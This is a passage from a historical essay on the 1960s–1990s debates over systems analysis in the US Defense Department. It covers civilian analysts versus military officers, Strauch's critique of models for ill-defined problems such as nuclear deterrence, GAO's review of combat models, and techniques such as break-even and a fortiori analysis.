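### Experience of which war?

The civilians replied that LeMay had learned a great deal about bombing from his raids on Germany and Japan, but that nobody had ever fought an enemy who could retaliate with nuclear weapons. In *Power, Expertise and the Military Profession* (1963), the political scientist Samuel Huntington wrote that American officers were reeling from a technological revolution and from a change of strategy, because their main task was now to deter a war rather than mobilise for one. Enthoven argued in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Choosing Strategies and Selecting Weapon Systems* (1964) that science and technology had "taken off" in the previous 20 years, which would mean that experience was going out of date faster than before.

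People still make this argument. Ramos (2022), in *The Importance of Professional Nuclear Policy Analysis*, discusses two physicists who held that everyone who talks about nuclear policy is an amateur because nobody has experienced nuclear war. Ramos, a weapons-laboratory physicist, disagreed, arguing that analysts need time and commitment to learn their skills. That is a good reason to prefer trained analysts, but not to prefer officers to trained civilians.

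Enthoven thought experience could even mislead. In American Heritage's *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, an interview he gave long after leaving the Pentagon, he used the B-70 bomber as an example. LeMay and his colleagues had spent their careers developing bombers that flew higher, faster and farther, because the danger had come from enemy fighters. The B-70 was the next step. Enthoven's staff objected that it would sit on a few bases where Soviet missiles could destroy it. The Air Force replied that it could launch the bombers on warning and call them back if the alarm was false. Enthoven answered that they would have to take off on warning because they were so vulnerable. Although he was relying on estimates of an attack nobody had seen, the officers' experience was of a different threat.

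He also pointed out that the services had budgets and roles to protect. When they bargained over money, an admiral represented aircraft carriers and a general represented bombers, but nobody represented Polaris because it was new and small. Rickover thought the civilians were biased too. He told senators in 1968 that the civilians' sole job was to make weapons cheaper, and quoted a Pentagon document on a new destroyer in which the main goal was a major reduction in lifetime cost rather than a better ship. These accusations give readers reason to be suspicious of both sides' estimates, but neither shows that a particular number was wrong.

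Experienced officers also disagreed with one another, so whoever chose between them could not rely on combat experience alone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White vs. LeMay* reports that in May 1954 General White raised the intercontinental ballistic missile to the top of the Air Force's research priorities over LeMay's heated objection. Both men later complained about defence intellectuals, but they had disagreed for years about one of the most important weapons of the period. LeMay had by far the more distinguished combat record. White had spent much of his career as an attaché and a staff officer, and the same magazine's *Just What the Air Force Needed* (1961) called him a "soldier-scholar". The services disagreed with one another as well. In 1956 a Senate inquiry into air power grew into a dispute over whether carriers could perform any part of the Strategic Air Command's mission.

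Rickover's own authority came from technical knowledge and an exceptionally long time in the job, not from combat. He spent the Second World War running the electrical section of the Navy's Bureau of Ships, and he described himself as an engineer. In the House Committee on Appropriations' *Department of Defense Appropriations for 1977* (1976), he counted 115 senior officials who had passed through the chain that approved his work and had stayed a little over two years on average. They included 11 Chiefs of Naval Operations, so admirals as well as civilians constantly had to learn about his programme. His record is a stronger argument for listening to people who know a machine well than for deferring to rank or to service in an earlier war.

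### Conventional war

Nobody had fought a nuclear war, but many officers had fought in a conventional one and knew about things such as bad weather, tired crews and late supplies that an analyst might leave out. American Heritage's *Military Vs. Civilian* includes an example from an Air Force colonel, in a letter replying to Enthoven's interview. Shortly before the build-up in Vietnam, the civilians had made the Air Force give up its F-105 fighter-bomber and buy the Navy's F-4, an interceptor. The colonel wrote that hundreds of experienced pilots had contributed ideas to the F-105, which had a built-in gun and a precise aiming system. The F-4 needed extensive changes even to carry a bomb. He claimed that the Air Force spent more on the F-4 and its modifications than it would have spent on more F-105s, and still had an unsuitable aircraft.

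Enthoven answered in *Military Vs. Civilian* that the F-105 was designed mainly for nuclear weapons, because Air Force leaders in the 1950s expected every war to be nuclear. He said the F-4 was more powerful and rugged, and safer because it had two engines. He added that many Air Force pilots had privately agreed with his office that the F-4 was the better all-round fighter for non-nuclear war. Neither man gave loss rates or costs, so their exchange cannot settle which aircraft was better. But Enthoven's appeal to the pilots shows that he too counted their experience as evidence about conventional combat, and disputed only whether the official Air Force position reflected it.

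Experience was less useful for questions that people could answer by counting. In an interview with WGBH, Enthoven recalled that Western military planners had treated one Soviet division as equal to one American division. The US Army said it needed 30,000 men in peacetime for a division and its supporting units, while the Soviet equivalent was less than half as large. Planners credited a Soviet army of about two million men with some 175 divisions, although the American army of about one million had 16. Enthoven's analysts could see that something was wrong with this comparison without having been in a battle. They would have needed other evidence to judge how well those soldiers would fight, and officers had a much better claim to be heard on that question.

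Officers could also fail to learn from a war while they were fighting it. Enthoven said that General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, did not think he needed rigorous analysis of which operations were effective. Enthoven was hardly a neutral witness, but the carrier dispute shows how such evidence could help officers argue their case. In 1963 the Navy had mostly relied on its officers' judgment to counter McNamara's, but by 1966 it could cite the number of sorties the *Enterprise* had flown.

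## Former analysts: a model cannot make an ill-defined problem objective

Counting sorties helped the Navy because both sides already agreed that sorties mattered. Ralph Strauch, a defence analyst at RAND, wrote about problems where people cannot agree even on what to count. In *A Critical Assessment of Quantitative Methodology as a Policy Analysis Tool* (1974), he argued that correct calculation cannot make the answer to such a problem objective, because the answer depends on judgments that analysts make outside the calculation. He criticised the habit of treating a choice of model as though it followed from the problem. He did not object to the mathematics, but remarked that nobody can fully understand gardening by examining rakes, hoes and shovels.

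### Shells and deterrence

Strauch called a problem "rigorously quantifiable" if it has the same structure as the model that represents it, at least for the question at hand. His example was the trajectory of an artillery shell. The analyst enters the shell's weight, the force of the charge, the elevation of the gun and the wind, solves Newton's equations and accepts the answer as a fact about the real shell. *Models, Data, and War* (1980), a General Accounting Office report to Congress, later gave a simple version that ignores the air. For a gun pointing up at 45 degrees, the range is the square of the shell's starting speed divided by the acceleration due to gravity. A shell that starts at 412.3 feet per second should therefore travel 412.3² ÷ 32.2, or about 5,279 feet (almost exactly a mile), and anyone can check this by firing the gun.

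Strauch's example of a "squishy" problem, one that no formulation captures unambiguously, was which nuclear forces the United States needed to deter a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. An analyst can write down a precise version of this question, but it doesn't hold up under scrutiny. People who understand ballistics agree on what a gunner can ignore, such as the phase of the moon, but people who have studied deterrence disagree about whether to ignore the personalities of Soviet leaders or what each government's intelligence service tells it about the other. They can start from the same facts, choose different models and reach different conclusions.

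Most problems in government lie somewhere between these two. Deciding how many spare parts to keep in a warehouse is "reasonably quantifiable", in Strauch's phrase, because a model can fit it well enough for practical purposes. He thought problems generally become squishier the more they depend on politics or human behaviour. One study can contain both kinds of problem. For example, physics and engineering can determine how much fuel a bomber needs to reach Moscow, but not whether having the bomber deters anybody.

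### What the analyst takes out and puts back

Strauch divided an analysis into three levels. The substantive problem is what the decision-maker wants to know, the formal problem is the simplified question that the model represents, and the mathematical model is a set of equations or a computer program. Analysts seldom write down the formal problem separately, but every analysis of a squishy problem contains one. The table compares the shell with "assured destruction", a measure of nuclear forces that had played a major part in American planning since the early 1960s.

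| | Shell | Assured destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive problem | Where will this shell land? | Is this nuclear force enough to deter the Soviet Union? |
| Formal problem | The same | Would it deter leaders who attack whenever they expect few enough Soviet deaths? |
| Mathematical model | Newton's equations | A calculation of one all-out nuclear exchange |
| Result | A distance | A number of Soviet deaths |
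| Formal conclusion | The same distance, for the real shell | Those leaders would or would not attack |
| Substantive conclusion | The shell will land there | The force is or is not adequate |

Three activities connect the levels. Formulation leads from the substantive problem down to the model, calculation produces a result, and interpretation leads from the result back up to a conclusion. During formulation, the analyst mostly removes things until the problem is small enough to solve. He can also add assumptions that make the mathematics easier, such as that political leaders behave rationally. During interpretation, he has to put back what he removed and correct for what he added.

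Judgment enters all of this work, even pure mathematics. A mathematician may find a proof by following a hunch, but once he has written it out, anyone can check each step without relying on the hunch. Strauch said judgment had then been "factored out" of the grounds for the result. The same is true of the shell, because other people can check both the arithmetic and the fit between Newton's equations and real projectiles. In a squishy problem they can check only the arithmetic, because no accepted test shows whether the formal problem is a fair substitute for the substantive one. The conclusion therefore still rests on the analyst's judgment, however well he calculates.

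Strauch used the example of a reservoir to show how badly a correct calculation can mislead. Suppose a reservoir is deeper in wet years, and an analyst uses regression, which fits a line to data, to relate its depth to local rainfall. The line might show that each extra metre of depth goes with 100 millimetres more rain. The water authority can control the depth, so an analyst who trusted the method alone would advise releasing less water to make it rain. The statistics contain no error, but the equation describes the same pattern whether rainfall is written as depending on depth or the other way round. The analyst has to know from elsewhere that rain fills reservoirs. Strauch wrote that several analyses of the Vietnam War in the late 1960s had relied on closely parallel arguments, but he did not name them, so his claim is not evidence that they did.

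### Two kinds of objectivity

Strauch argued that people call science objective for two different reasons. Its results are "free-standing": they rest on logic and facts that others can verify without trusting whoever produced them. Scientists are also supposed to be unprejudiced, which means they have no preferred answer and try to see things as they are. The two usually go together in the natural sciences, but neither implies the other. A biased physicist can write a valid proof, and a fair-minded analyst can reach a conclusion that others cannot verify without relying on his judgment.

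Strauch thought that people who work on squishy problems usually have to choose between giving an answer that looks free-standing and being unprejudiced, and that they should choose to be unprejudiced. An analyst who insists on a free-standing answer must leave out whatever he cannot quantify. Strauch considered this a severe prejudice, because the analyst has decided what matters before looking at the problem. Tribe had complained that the techniques favoured values that were easy to measure. Strauch's point also covers facts, since an analyst may leave out something that everyone agrees is important because he has no equation for it.

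Strauch also distinguished two ways to use a model. An analyst uses it as a surrogate if he takes the model's solution as the answer to the real problem. He uses it as a perspective if he combines it with other things he knows about the problem. Strauch compared this with looking at a flat drawing of a cube. Most people who want the shortest route between two points over the cube's surface would not just draw a straight line between them on the paper. They know that the drawing represents a solid object, so they take account of the faces the route has to cross.

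The same equations can serve as a surrogate or a perspective, depending on how the analyst thinks about them. When two models meant as surrogates disagree, at least one must be wrong. But two perspectives that disagree may both be sound, like the blind men's descriptions of different parts of an elephant, and the analyst can learn something by working out how they fit together.

In his study of the *Pueblo*, an American ship that North Korea seized in January 1968, Strauch used a model as a perspective. He wanted to know how well officials had assessed the risk of the ship's mission. He used statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to list what a sound assessment should consider, then compared the officials' assessment with that list. He put no numbers on the risks because he did not think they could be quantified.

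### The gnome in the Kremlin

The assured destruction calculation assumed that Soviet missiles and bombers did as much damage as they could to American nuclear forces, and that whatever survived struck Soviet cities. An American force passed if Soviet deaths exceeded a set level. Any two analysts who used the same inputs would get the same number of deaths, but the claim that this number would deter the Soviet Union depended on judgment.

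Taken literally, the test describes Soviet leaders who always want to go to war and hold back only because of their calculations. Strauch imagined a "gnome in the basement" of the Kremlin who calculated expected deaths every Friday night and advised an attack on Saturday if they were too low. With a hypothetical threshold of 50 million deaths, the gnome would recommend peace at 51 million and war at 49 million. No real government behaves like this, so the model is a poor surrogate for a government's decisions.

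It is still a useful perspective. A force that would deter even the gnome would probably deter any Soviet leadership that cared about the survival of its society, however it made decisions, so the conclusion that the force is large enough depends little on whether the gnome is realistic. But analysts also used him to argue that Soviet leaders would be strongly tempted to attack the Minuteman missiles, because American calculations showed that the missiles might be vulnerable. That conclusion holds only if real Soviet leaders made much the same calculation and saw the question in much the same terms. The mathematics did not show that the model supported the first conclusion much better than the second.

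The test could also settle a policy question without anyone noticing. It covered only what Strauch called a "spasm" war, in which each side fires everything. Planners might have believed that no other nuclear war was worth preparing for, or they might just have wanted a problem they could solve. In the early 1960s, when the United States had many types of nuclear weapons and far more of them than the Soviet Union, the test mainly showed whether the total was sufficient. Strauch believed that many analysts had since begun treating it as the main goal in designing the force. A force designed only to pass the test might be of little use in a more limited war. He took no side on whether that was acceptable, but he objected to deciding it by default. His account of the change is a practitioner's impression of his colleagues, and he did not trace it through planning documents.

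### Whether stated assumptions are enough

A few years earlier, Strauch had told a colleague that one of RAND's studies of nuclear forces was too simple to support the conclusions people were drawing from it. The colleague replied that the study used generally accepted methods and stated its assumptions, and that the client could decide whether the assumptions made sense. He added, "You've got to learn to ignore your gut feelings."

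Strauch thought that this defence works for a shell but not for deterrence. Conclusions are reliable if every assumption behind them is as reliable as a law of physics, but assumptions that are only rough perspectives may not fit together. He illustrated this with a drawing of an impossible object. A carpenter could build what the left half shows or what the right half shows, but not the whole. Similarly, some studies started from assumptions that each looked plausible and ended with political leaders starting a global nuclear war to win "points" on a scale that analysts had invented to compare weapons. Somebody therefore has to judge the whole as well as the parts. This is a problem for Enthoven's view that stating assumptions protects the reader, because a reader could accept every assumption and still be misled.

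Strauch called the usual arrangement between analysts and officials a charade. The analyst claimed to report only what the numbers showed, and the official pretended to believe him while privately deciding how much of the study to use. Strauch doubted that this was harmless, because an organisation could end up working with an account of its problems that most of its members knew was inadequate. He admitted that nobody could determine objectively whether the charade did harm.

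He took seriously the argument that a model can help people think even if it is wrong, and tested it with the example of a toy eight ball that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. A man who discusses with the ball whether to buy a motorcycle or a station wagon may remember his four children and large dog, and choose sensibly. The discussion has helped him, but if he credits the ball, he may follow its advice next time against his own good sense.

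Strauch found a more serious case in computer models of a war between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. When one side is much stronger, a model can probably predict the winner, but people can do that without a model. When the sides are closely matched, the result has often depended on how well the generals used their forces, and few of the models accounted for generalship. Their designers could answer that they were only comparing weapons, but Strauch argued that this was no safer. If a simulated war ends the same way after NATO gains one air wing and loses two armoured divisions, that does not show that NATO could make that trade. An analyst would first need to know why the result stayed the same, and whether the reason applied to real combat.

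His argument is stronger against predictions than against comparisons. Omitting a factor does not distort a comparison if it affects both options equally, as the guess of 2 targets per aircraft did in the example of the two bomber forces. Generalship might well favour one option, because a good commander can do more with some forces than with others. But that is also a judgment, and Strauch's argument does not show which comparisons it would change.

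### How to recognise good judgment

Strauch thought that models of squishy problems had often produced valuable insights, usually because the analyst had seen which calculation to make and had interpreted it well. He did not want analysts to stop building such models, but it is hard for anyone else to recognise an analyst who can do this.

Strauch wanted readers to judge a study's formulation and interpretation as well as its mathematics, and he wanted analysts to document all three so that others could criticise them. But he also held that part of an analyst's understanding is intuitive and can't be fully put into words, so readers can fully appreciate the conclusion only if they already understand the problem in a similar way. That may be true, but a careless analyst could use it as an excuse whenever somebody disagreed with him. Strauch conceded that he could say little in general about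 what made a conclusion valid. His scheme also assumed that one person did the whole analysis. He knew that a large computer program might have no single identifiable author, and he wrote that he had no pat answer for work divided among many people.

His examples suggest more practical tests than his theory does. The gnome example suggests checking whether a study's conclusion would hold under another plausible model. This goes further than most sensitivity analysis, which changes the numbers within a single model. Quade and Boucher's comparison of three invented weapons would fail this test, since the ranking changed when a square root replaced a logarithm. The NATO case suggests checking whether the model responds to factors that have decided similar events in the past.

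An outsider can apply both tests without sharing the analyst's intuition. The tests are better at exposing bad analysis than at confirming good analysis, because someone still has to decide which other models are plausible. Events may not show whether an analysis was right either. If the Soviet Union does not attack, the American force may have been adequate, or Soviet leaders may never have wanted a war. Generals and politicians who rely on unaided judgment face the same problem, so Strauch's argument gives no reason to trust them more than the analysts.

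### Congress's auditors and the Pentagon

GAO adopted much of Strauch's argument and credited him for it. Its staff reviewed more than 900 technical reports and articles dating back to the Second World War, most of which the Defense Department had published or paid for, and interviewed officials and researchers. The department estimated that it spent about a quarter of a billion dollars a year on quantitative studies. GAO's main distinction was between calculations based on scientific fact and those based on "quantified judgment". It concentrated on models of conventional war, and quoted the analyst J. A. Stockfisch as saying that this field had no generally accepted theory of combat.

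One of its examples was the "breakpoint", the percentage of casualties at which a model makes one side stop fighting. Changing a single breakpoint slightly could drastically alter the policy that the model seemed to support. GAO found that this rule was a mathematical convenience and that it conflicted in several ways with the evidence on how real battles had ended. A model needs some rule for ending battles, but a reader who does not know about the rule cannot interpret the result.

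The report compared a model to a glass beaker partly full of sand. The sand stands for established science, and the clear part above it stands for assumptions, which need to be transparent to a decision-maker. The beaker for the artillery shell model is full. GAO hoped to base the other models on more established science through historical research and mock battles at the Army's planned National Training Center, where instruments would record what each unit did.

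It also called for the department's analysts to share a consistent framework on central issues. If two offices use different models, it argued, nobody can tell whether their recommendations differ because of their judgments or because of the models. This is hard to reconcile with Strauch's view that different models can reveal different sides of a problem. A common model makes disagreements easier to trace, but everyone who uses it leaves out the same things.

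GAO recommended that the Secretary of Defense reassess how the department managed its models. It proposed that the organisation of the Joint Chiefs become the principal adviser on how combat works. It also wanted Congress to insist on clearly understanding a study's assumptions, or else on knowing which decision-makers had taken part, what experience they had and which institutions they belonged to.

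The department had replied to a draft in September 1979. It praised the chapter that drew on Strauch but saw no need for new arrangements. It wrote that the Joint Chiefs already had a scientific adviser and that a standing directive required every study to document its assumptions. GAO called the directive excellent but doubted that the department enforced it. GAO cited a study of how many tanks to hold in reserve for a war, which had gone to senior officials for a decision. One analyst had controlled the model from beginning to end, and nobody had documented it.

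The two sides disagreed most sharply about whether Congress needed to know who was behind a study. The department held that an analysis should "stand solely on its own merits", regardless of the reputation or affiliation of the people involved. GAO replied by quoting the department's own letter, which said that the workings of a model seldom went beyond the study director, and that the director's judgment usually determined how far the study relied on the model. In Strauch's terms, the department had described its studies as dependent on judgment and then claimed they were free-standing. GAO had the stronger argument, and it sensibly concluded that Congress should have access to the responsible analyst when a study could not stand alone. The department's principle still has some value, because a legislator who knows where an analyst works may dismiss a sound study for that reason.

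### A base of sand

A decade later, people who built combat models for a living were equally harsh. In *The Base of Sand Problem*, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) called the Defense Department's approach to developing and using such models "fatally flawed". Their paper grew out of a workshop that RAND hosted in December 1989. The participants came from RAND, Lawrence Livermore and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and all had designed and used military models. The sand in the paper's title means a weak foundation, whereas in GAO's report it stood for solid knowledge.

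Davis and Blumenthal found that the department was becoming more dependent on models while paying far too little attention to whether their contents were valid. Many models were inadequate, analysts seldom evaluated them properly, and there was confusion about the models' assumptions. Davis and Blumenthal blamed several things, including poor communication between the people who planned operations and those who planned future forces, but most of all the lack of a vigorous military science. They wrote that this would be a social science, with variables that nobody could measure accurately. Their diagnosis is itself expert judgment, but they had professional reasons to defend their models.

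They shared Strauch's view of what models are good for. They wanted the department to treat models less as "answer machines" than as frameworks for exploring a problem and communicating what people knew about it, including their subjective knowledge and uncertainty. They questioned the word "validation" because it suggested a precision that was not possible in military science.

As a remedy, Davis and Blumenthal proposed an Office of Military Science that would pay for historical research, have analysts compare models with one another, and publish the results along with any disagreements about what they meant. Outsiders could then see whether a conclusion held when the model changed. But they did not want the office to approve or reject models centrally, which they thought was unscientific and likely to cause bureaucratic mischief. The sponsor of each study would decide whether its model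 was suitable, and in the Pentagon that sponsor could be a service defending one of its weapons.

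## Defenders: stated assumptions can be challenged, unstated judgment cannot

Defenders of systems analysis agreed with much of this criticism, but they preferred the method to the way the Pentagon had chosen weapons before 1961 because it let outsiders see what a conclusion depended on. Enthoven made this case in an address to naval officers that the U.S. Naval Institute published in 1964. He said that people chose all weapons by judgment and always would, and he called the supposed contest between judgment and computers a red herring. He thought it mattered more whether the people judging had reliable data and clear questions. He had seen many bad studies, and he thought the method was at about the stage of medicine in the late nineteenth century, which had only just begun to do more good than harm.

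### Opinions with their reasons attached

At RAND, Kahn and Mann (1957) distinguished three kinds of conclusion in *Techniques of Systems Analysis*. An executive's intuitive judgment rests on experience, and a listener can only decide whether to trust the executive. Other people can establish a scientific fact for themselves by repeating the experiment or calculation. Kahn and Mann placed a third kind, the considered opinion, between these two. The analyst sets out the logic behind a judgment, usually in numbers. The opinion's value still depends on who holds it, and at worst it is a long rationalisation of a decision the analyst had already made. But readers who can see the logic may be able to use it to form their own opinion.

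That is a much smaller claim than the Defense Department's later one that a study should stand solely on its own merits, and in making it Kahn and Mann conceded much of what Strauch would later say about squishy problems. They also admitted that they could not show in their book whether analysis was enough better than guessing to make a difference. Someone would have to examine past studies critically to find out.

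Hitch thought the trouble with intuition was that nobody could tell whether it was any good without checking it analytically. He pointed out that most people without statistical training think two people in a group of 25 are very unlikely to share a birthday, but the chance is about 57 per cent. He also cited election forecasts, where calculation had a mixed record. On election night in 1952, the UNIVAC computer forecast the result correctly from a few early returns, but the experts disagreed so strongly that they suppressed the forecast. Two years later the computer was badly wrong and the experts did fairly well. In both cases the election results soon showed which forecast was better. The Pentagon's analysts had no such test for a bomber that might never go to war, so they relied much more on other people to find their mistakes.

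Enthoven gave the naval officers an example. Two years earlier, his staff had noticed that one of the services was buying much the same non-nuclear bombs for its fighter-bombers as it had ten years before, although the aircraft had become far better and more expensive. They calculated that more accurate and more lethal weapons would be worth their higher price. The service's first reaction, as Enthoven told it, was that it had fought the Second World War with iron bombs and knew best. It had counted only the cost of the bombs used to destroy each target and left out the aircraft and the pilot.

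For example, suppose each flight costs $10,000 for the aircraft and crew. A plain bomb costs $1,000 and hits once in 10 flights, while an accurate one costs $5,000 and hits once in 4. If the analyst counts only the bombs, a hit costs $10,000 with plain bombs and $20,000 with accurate ones, so the plain bomb looks cheaper. Including the flights raises the cost of a hit to $110,000 with plain bombs and $60,000 with accurate ones.

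A critic then pointed out that Enthoven's staff had taken their accuracy figures from test ranges, where pilots face no enemy fire. The services called the effect of enemy fire on accuracy the "scare factor". In the invented example, if enemy fire cut the accurate bomb to one hit in 8 flights and did not affect the plain bomb, the accurate bomb's cost per hit would double to $120,000, and the plain bomb would cost less per hit. The critic thought he had disproved the whole method. Enthoven replied that the critic had confirmed it, because he could say exactly what was wrong with the analysis and how to fix it. The staff revised the assumption, and the two sides went on to develop another weapon that promised to cost less and be more effective than either side's original choice.

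It is a good answer, but it would let analysts count any mistake that someone found as a success. The correction also depended on knowing what enemy fire does to a pilot's aim, which is the kind of knowledge the officers said the civilians lacked. When Enthoven spoke, the two sides were still arguing over how much accuracy a pilot loses in combat, so stating the assumption had not settled it. The example shows that a critic could correct a calculation, but it doesn't show how often critics did.

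### The alternative to analysis

Enthoven's strongest argument was that if the analysts did not decide, people with narrower interests would. In his oral history, he said that most people in the Defense Department saw their job as advancing their own project, their own service or the department. He contrasted them with McNamara, who told officials at meetings with other agencies that he was a cabinet officer of the United States and answered to the President and the government as a whole.

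*How much is enough?* (Enthoven and Smith, 1971) has a chapter on why the Secretary needed independent analysts. Enthoven returned to the question in his American Heritage interview, where he said that cost-effectiveness had no powerful interest group behind it. People who wanted less defence spending did not much care how the rest was spent, and people who wanted more did not seem to care either. The services understated the cost of a weapon to get Congress to approve it, and might say a billion dollars when they knew it would be ten. His office's own estimates for the B-70 bomber and the antiballistic missile system were considerably higher. It also found forts in South Dakota that had seen no action for a hundred years, but that senators defended because local shopkeepers depended on them.

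Wildavsky would have called the shopkeepers' influence a normal part of politics, and Enthoven eventually came close to agreeing when he said he preferred a legislature that had to win re-election. But Enthoven's point still holds, because taxpayers who want a useful army for their money are usually not represented in the bargaining.

Analysts could be independent of the services. In the late 1950s RAND told the Air Force that the Navy's Polaris was a good weapon and that the Air Force should not fight it. But RAND gave this advice in confidence and did not discuss it with the Army, the Navy or the press, so outsiders could not challenge its assumptions. McNamara's analysts were independent of the services but not of McNamara. Quade and Boucher warned that an analyst could become so saturated with a decision-maker's ideas that he lost his objectivity.

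### RAND's list of its own mistakes

RAND itself taught many of the critics' points. The short paper *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959) stressed that the question, not the model, was important. *Some Problems Associated with Systems Analysis* (Quade, 1966) separated difficulties inherent in the problem, such as choosing a measure of effectiveness, from those the analyst brings to it, such as bias. Quade's chapter in Quade and Boucher lists 16 common fallacies and draws several examples from studies he had worked on.

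A guess can become data without anybody intending it. Quade's team compared thousands of possible bomber designs in simulated campaigns and found that the number of engines had a large effect on how many bombers survived. When the team asked the designers what it would cost to add engines, it learned that they had specified only the total thrust and had never decided on the number of engines. Whoever prepared the data had counted the engines in the drawings, and the artist had put them in because the aircraft looked wrong without them. Quade's remedy was to have somebody on the team who knew at least a little about every important field, although he admitted that a study might not have the time or money for this.

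In 1948, for his first systems analysis, Quade spent several months studying the tail guns of a future bomber. He wanted to know how much the chance of hitting an attacking fighter fell because a gunner does not aim each shot independently. After solving this problem, he saw a test of an early guided rocket, and some days later he realized that the new bombers would rarely get close enough to a fighter to use machine guns. He advised spending more of a study deciding what the problem is.

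Another analyst borrowed a model that Quade's team had built for groups of three to five bombers, on the assumption that the defenders would spread their fire evenly over all the attackers. The analyst put in 750 to 900 bombers, found that hardly any would take enough hits to crash, and recommended sending the whole fleet to each target in turn. Quade had to argue quite a bit to persuade him that the assumption made no sense for so many aircraft. Quade advised readers to be cautious about any neat solution that went against experience.

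The most damaging example for the defenders' case is a 1952 RAND comparison of bombers and missiles. It left out the possibility that an enemy might destroy one kind of weapon on the ground more easily than the other. Quade blamed a "party line", a belief so common in an organisation that nobody thinks to question it, and recalled that none of the people RAND briefed had objected to the omission. Outsiders can dispute a written assumption, but they are much less likely to notice one that the analyst made without realising it. Quade recommended consulting people who already disliked the proposal. British researchers, for instance, had learned how to blind radar with strips of foil from a physicist who worked on a rival technology and resented hearing that only his own was vulnerable.

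Quade also wrote that elaborate calculations tend to make people think the analyst has considered more than he has. A client could not repeat a study and seldom had time to go through it carefully, so he had to take much of it on faith. Quade's remedy was for analysts to tell the client how they had dealt with the subjective parts. This defence is more modest than that of Enthoven, who compared good analysis to a scientific result that any other scientist could reproduce. Quade said that anyone who examined actual studies would still find the same mistakes, even though analysts had been taught about them.

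### Three ways to handle an unknown number

Analysts could also reduce how much depended on a guess, for example through sensitivity analysis. Enthoven's staff often repeated a calculation with optimistic, pessimistic and most likely estimates. Fisher (1966) argued in *The Analytical Bases of Systems Analysis* that finding the best possible force was extremely difficult when the decision concerned the distant future, and that analysts could contribute more by showing decision-makers which assumptions mattered.

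In break-even analysis, the analyst works out what value of an unknown number would change the decision. Enthoven's example was the claim that nuclear power gives a surface ship "a major increase in effectiveness". If a nuclear ship costs a third more, the same money buys either four conventional ships or three nuclear ones. The nuclear ships are the better buy only if each is more than a third more effective than a conventional one. An admiral who claims a major increase still has only an opinion, but he now has to say whether he means more than a third.

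In the example of the two bomber forces, the break-even point was 48%, because B's 96 targets are 48% of the 200 that A could destroy without losses. The analyst only has to judge whether A's survival rate is above or below 48%. If one officer expects 10% of A to survive and another expects 30%, their estimates differ by a factor of three, but both should still choose B.

Hitch applied the same reasoning to time. A government might have to choose between buying a missile defence now and waiting for a better one. Nobody knows how long the better one will take, but an analyst can calculate the delay at which waiting stops being worthwhile. Engineers then only have to judge whether the better one will take longer than that. They are more likely to be right about this narrow question in their own field than about the whole of air defence.

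In the a fortiori analysis that Wildavsky described, the analyst settles every doubt in favour of the rival option. Suppose the analyst prefers B, and the highest survival rate that anyone seriously proposes for A is 40%, while the lowest for B is 70%. A then destroys 100 × 0.4 × 2 = 80 targets and B destroys 60 × 0.7 × 2 = 84. B wins even with the rates that most favour A, so it also wins with any other survival rates within these ranges. But if the lowest estimate for B were 60%, B would destroy only 72 targets, and the test would prove nothing because the analyst deliberately tilted it towards A.

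Wohlstetter included such comparisons in his 1958 talk to the Air Force. Albert Madansky, who wrote the chapter on uncertainty in Quade and Boucher, used the name for a related test, in which an analyst drops any option that does worse than another in every situation considered. He added that the test seldom leaves only one option, because one weapon is usually better in some situations and another in the rest.

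All three methods work well when the difference between the options is large. Hitch described a RAND study of interceptors whose weapons gave each one an estimated 50 per cent chance of destroying a bomber it met. Most experienced Air Force officers thought this was very good, because it was much better than anything in the Second World War. But getting an interceptor into position cost so much that even lavish spending on its weapons hardly changed the total. Heavier armament would raise the defence's ability to destroy bombers by nearly half, and the extra weight would reduce the aircraft's performance by about 5 per cent. These estimates could have been badly wrong without changing the advice. Hitch was sure that some officers had worked this out in their heads, but the Air Force did not change its policy until RAND presented the analysis.

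### When these methods fail

Break-even analysis is less helpful when several numbers are uncertain. The 48% figure depends on the analyst's guesses about B's survival rate and how many sheltered aircraft the money buys.

| Assumption about B | Targets destroyed by B | Share of A that must survive for A to win |
|---|---|---|
| 60 aircraft, 80% survive | 96 | more than 48% |
| 60 aircraft, 60% survive | 72 | more than 36% |
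| 60 aircraft, 90% survive | 108 | more than 54% |
| 50 aircraft, 60% survive | 60 | more than 30% |
| 70 aircraft, 90% survive | 126 | more than 63% |

With just two doubtful numbers, the threshold could be anywhere from 30% to 63%. Even an officer who correctly expects half of A to survive can no longer tell which force to buy. Real studies had many more doubtful numbers. Kahn and Mann described a deliberately simple war in which each side chose among a few budgets, ways of dividing them, and tactics, and they counted 32,400 cases. They reduced that number by using approximations that their earlier calculations had shown to be reasonable. A reader who wanted to challenge the result would have had to follow those calculations too.

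Testing more cases does not help if the analyst tests only the favourites. Quade and Boucher quoted the story of a farmer who has to plant before he knows the weather. An analyst tells him that corn is best in a wet year, oats in a moderate one and wheat in a dry one. The farmer asks what happens if he guesses wrong, and learns that each crop does disastrously in the other kinds of weather. He then asks about the crops the analyst had rejected. One of them, cane, is never the best but does fairly well in any weather, and he chooses it because he dislikes risk. A neighbour who liked risk could see the same results and plant corn. The analysis shows both of them what they are choosing, but it cannot determine how much risk a farmer ought to take.

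Sometimes the best response to uncertainty was to pay for the ability to change plans later. McNamara had the government build an extra factory for Minuteman missiles, which Enthoven said they never expected to use. The factory would let the United States respond sooner if the Soviet force grew faster than expected, and it cost far less than building missiles against a threat that might never appear. RAND was still working on the problem of planning for an unknown future half a century later, when Davis (2012) reviewed two decades of changes in how its analysts treated uncertainty.

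None of these methods helps much when people disagree about the measure. If one official wants to destroy as many targets as possible and another wants a force that looks less threatening, there is no survival rate at which they should both switch from B to A. The ship example also has the same weakness as the Navy's 1948 submarine calculation, because it assumes that enough ordinary ships can make up for better ones. Hitch accepted that analysts could often say only that one system suited one goal and another system suited a different goal.

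The model may also be wrong in a way that changing its numbers will not reveal. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, thought that hardly anyone had properly tested the main combat models against reality, and that most of them never could be tested that way. He argued that people could still use them fruitfully, but that no theory explained how to do so or what the results were worth.

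### Vietnam

Critics still cited the Vietnam War in 2025 as the great failure of McNamara's methods. They usually point to the body count, the number of enemy dead that American units reported, which officials used to measure progress. A high count did not mean that the enemy was close to giving up, and units that wanted to look successful had a reason to exaggerate. Enthoven and Smith argued that the war had suffered from too little independent analysis.

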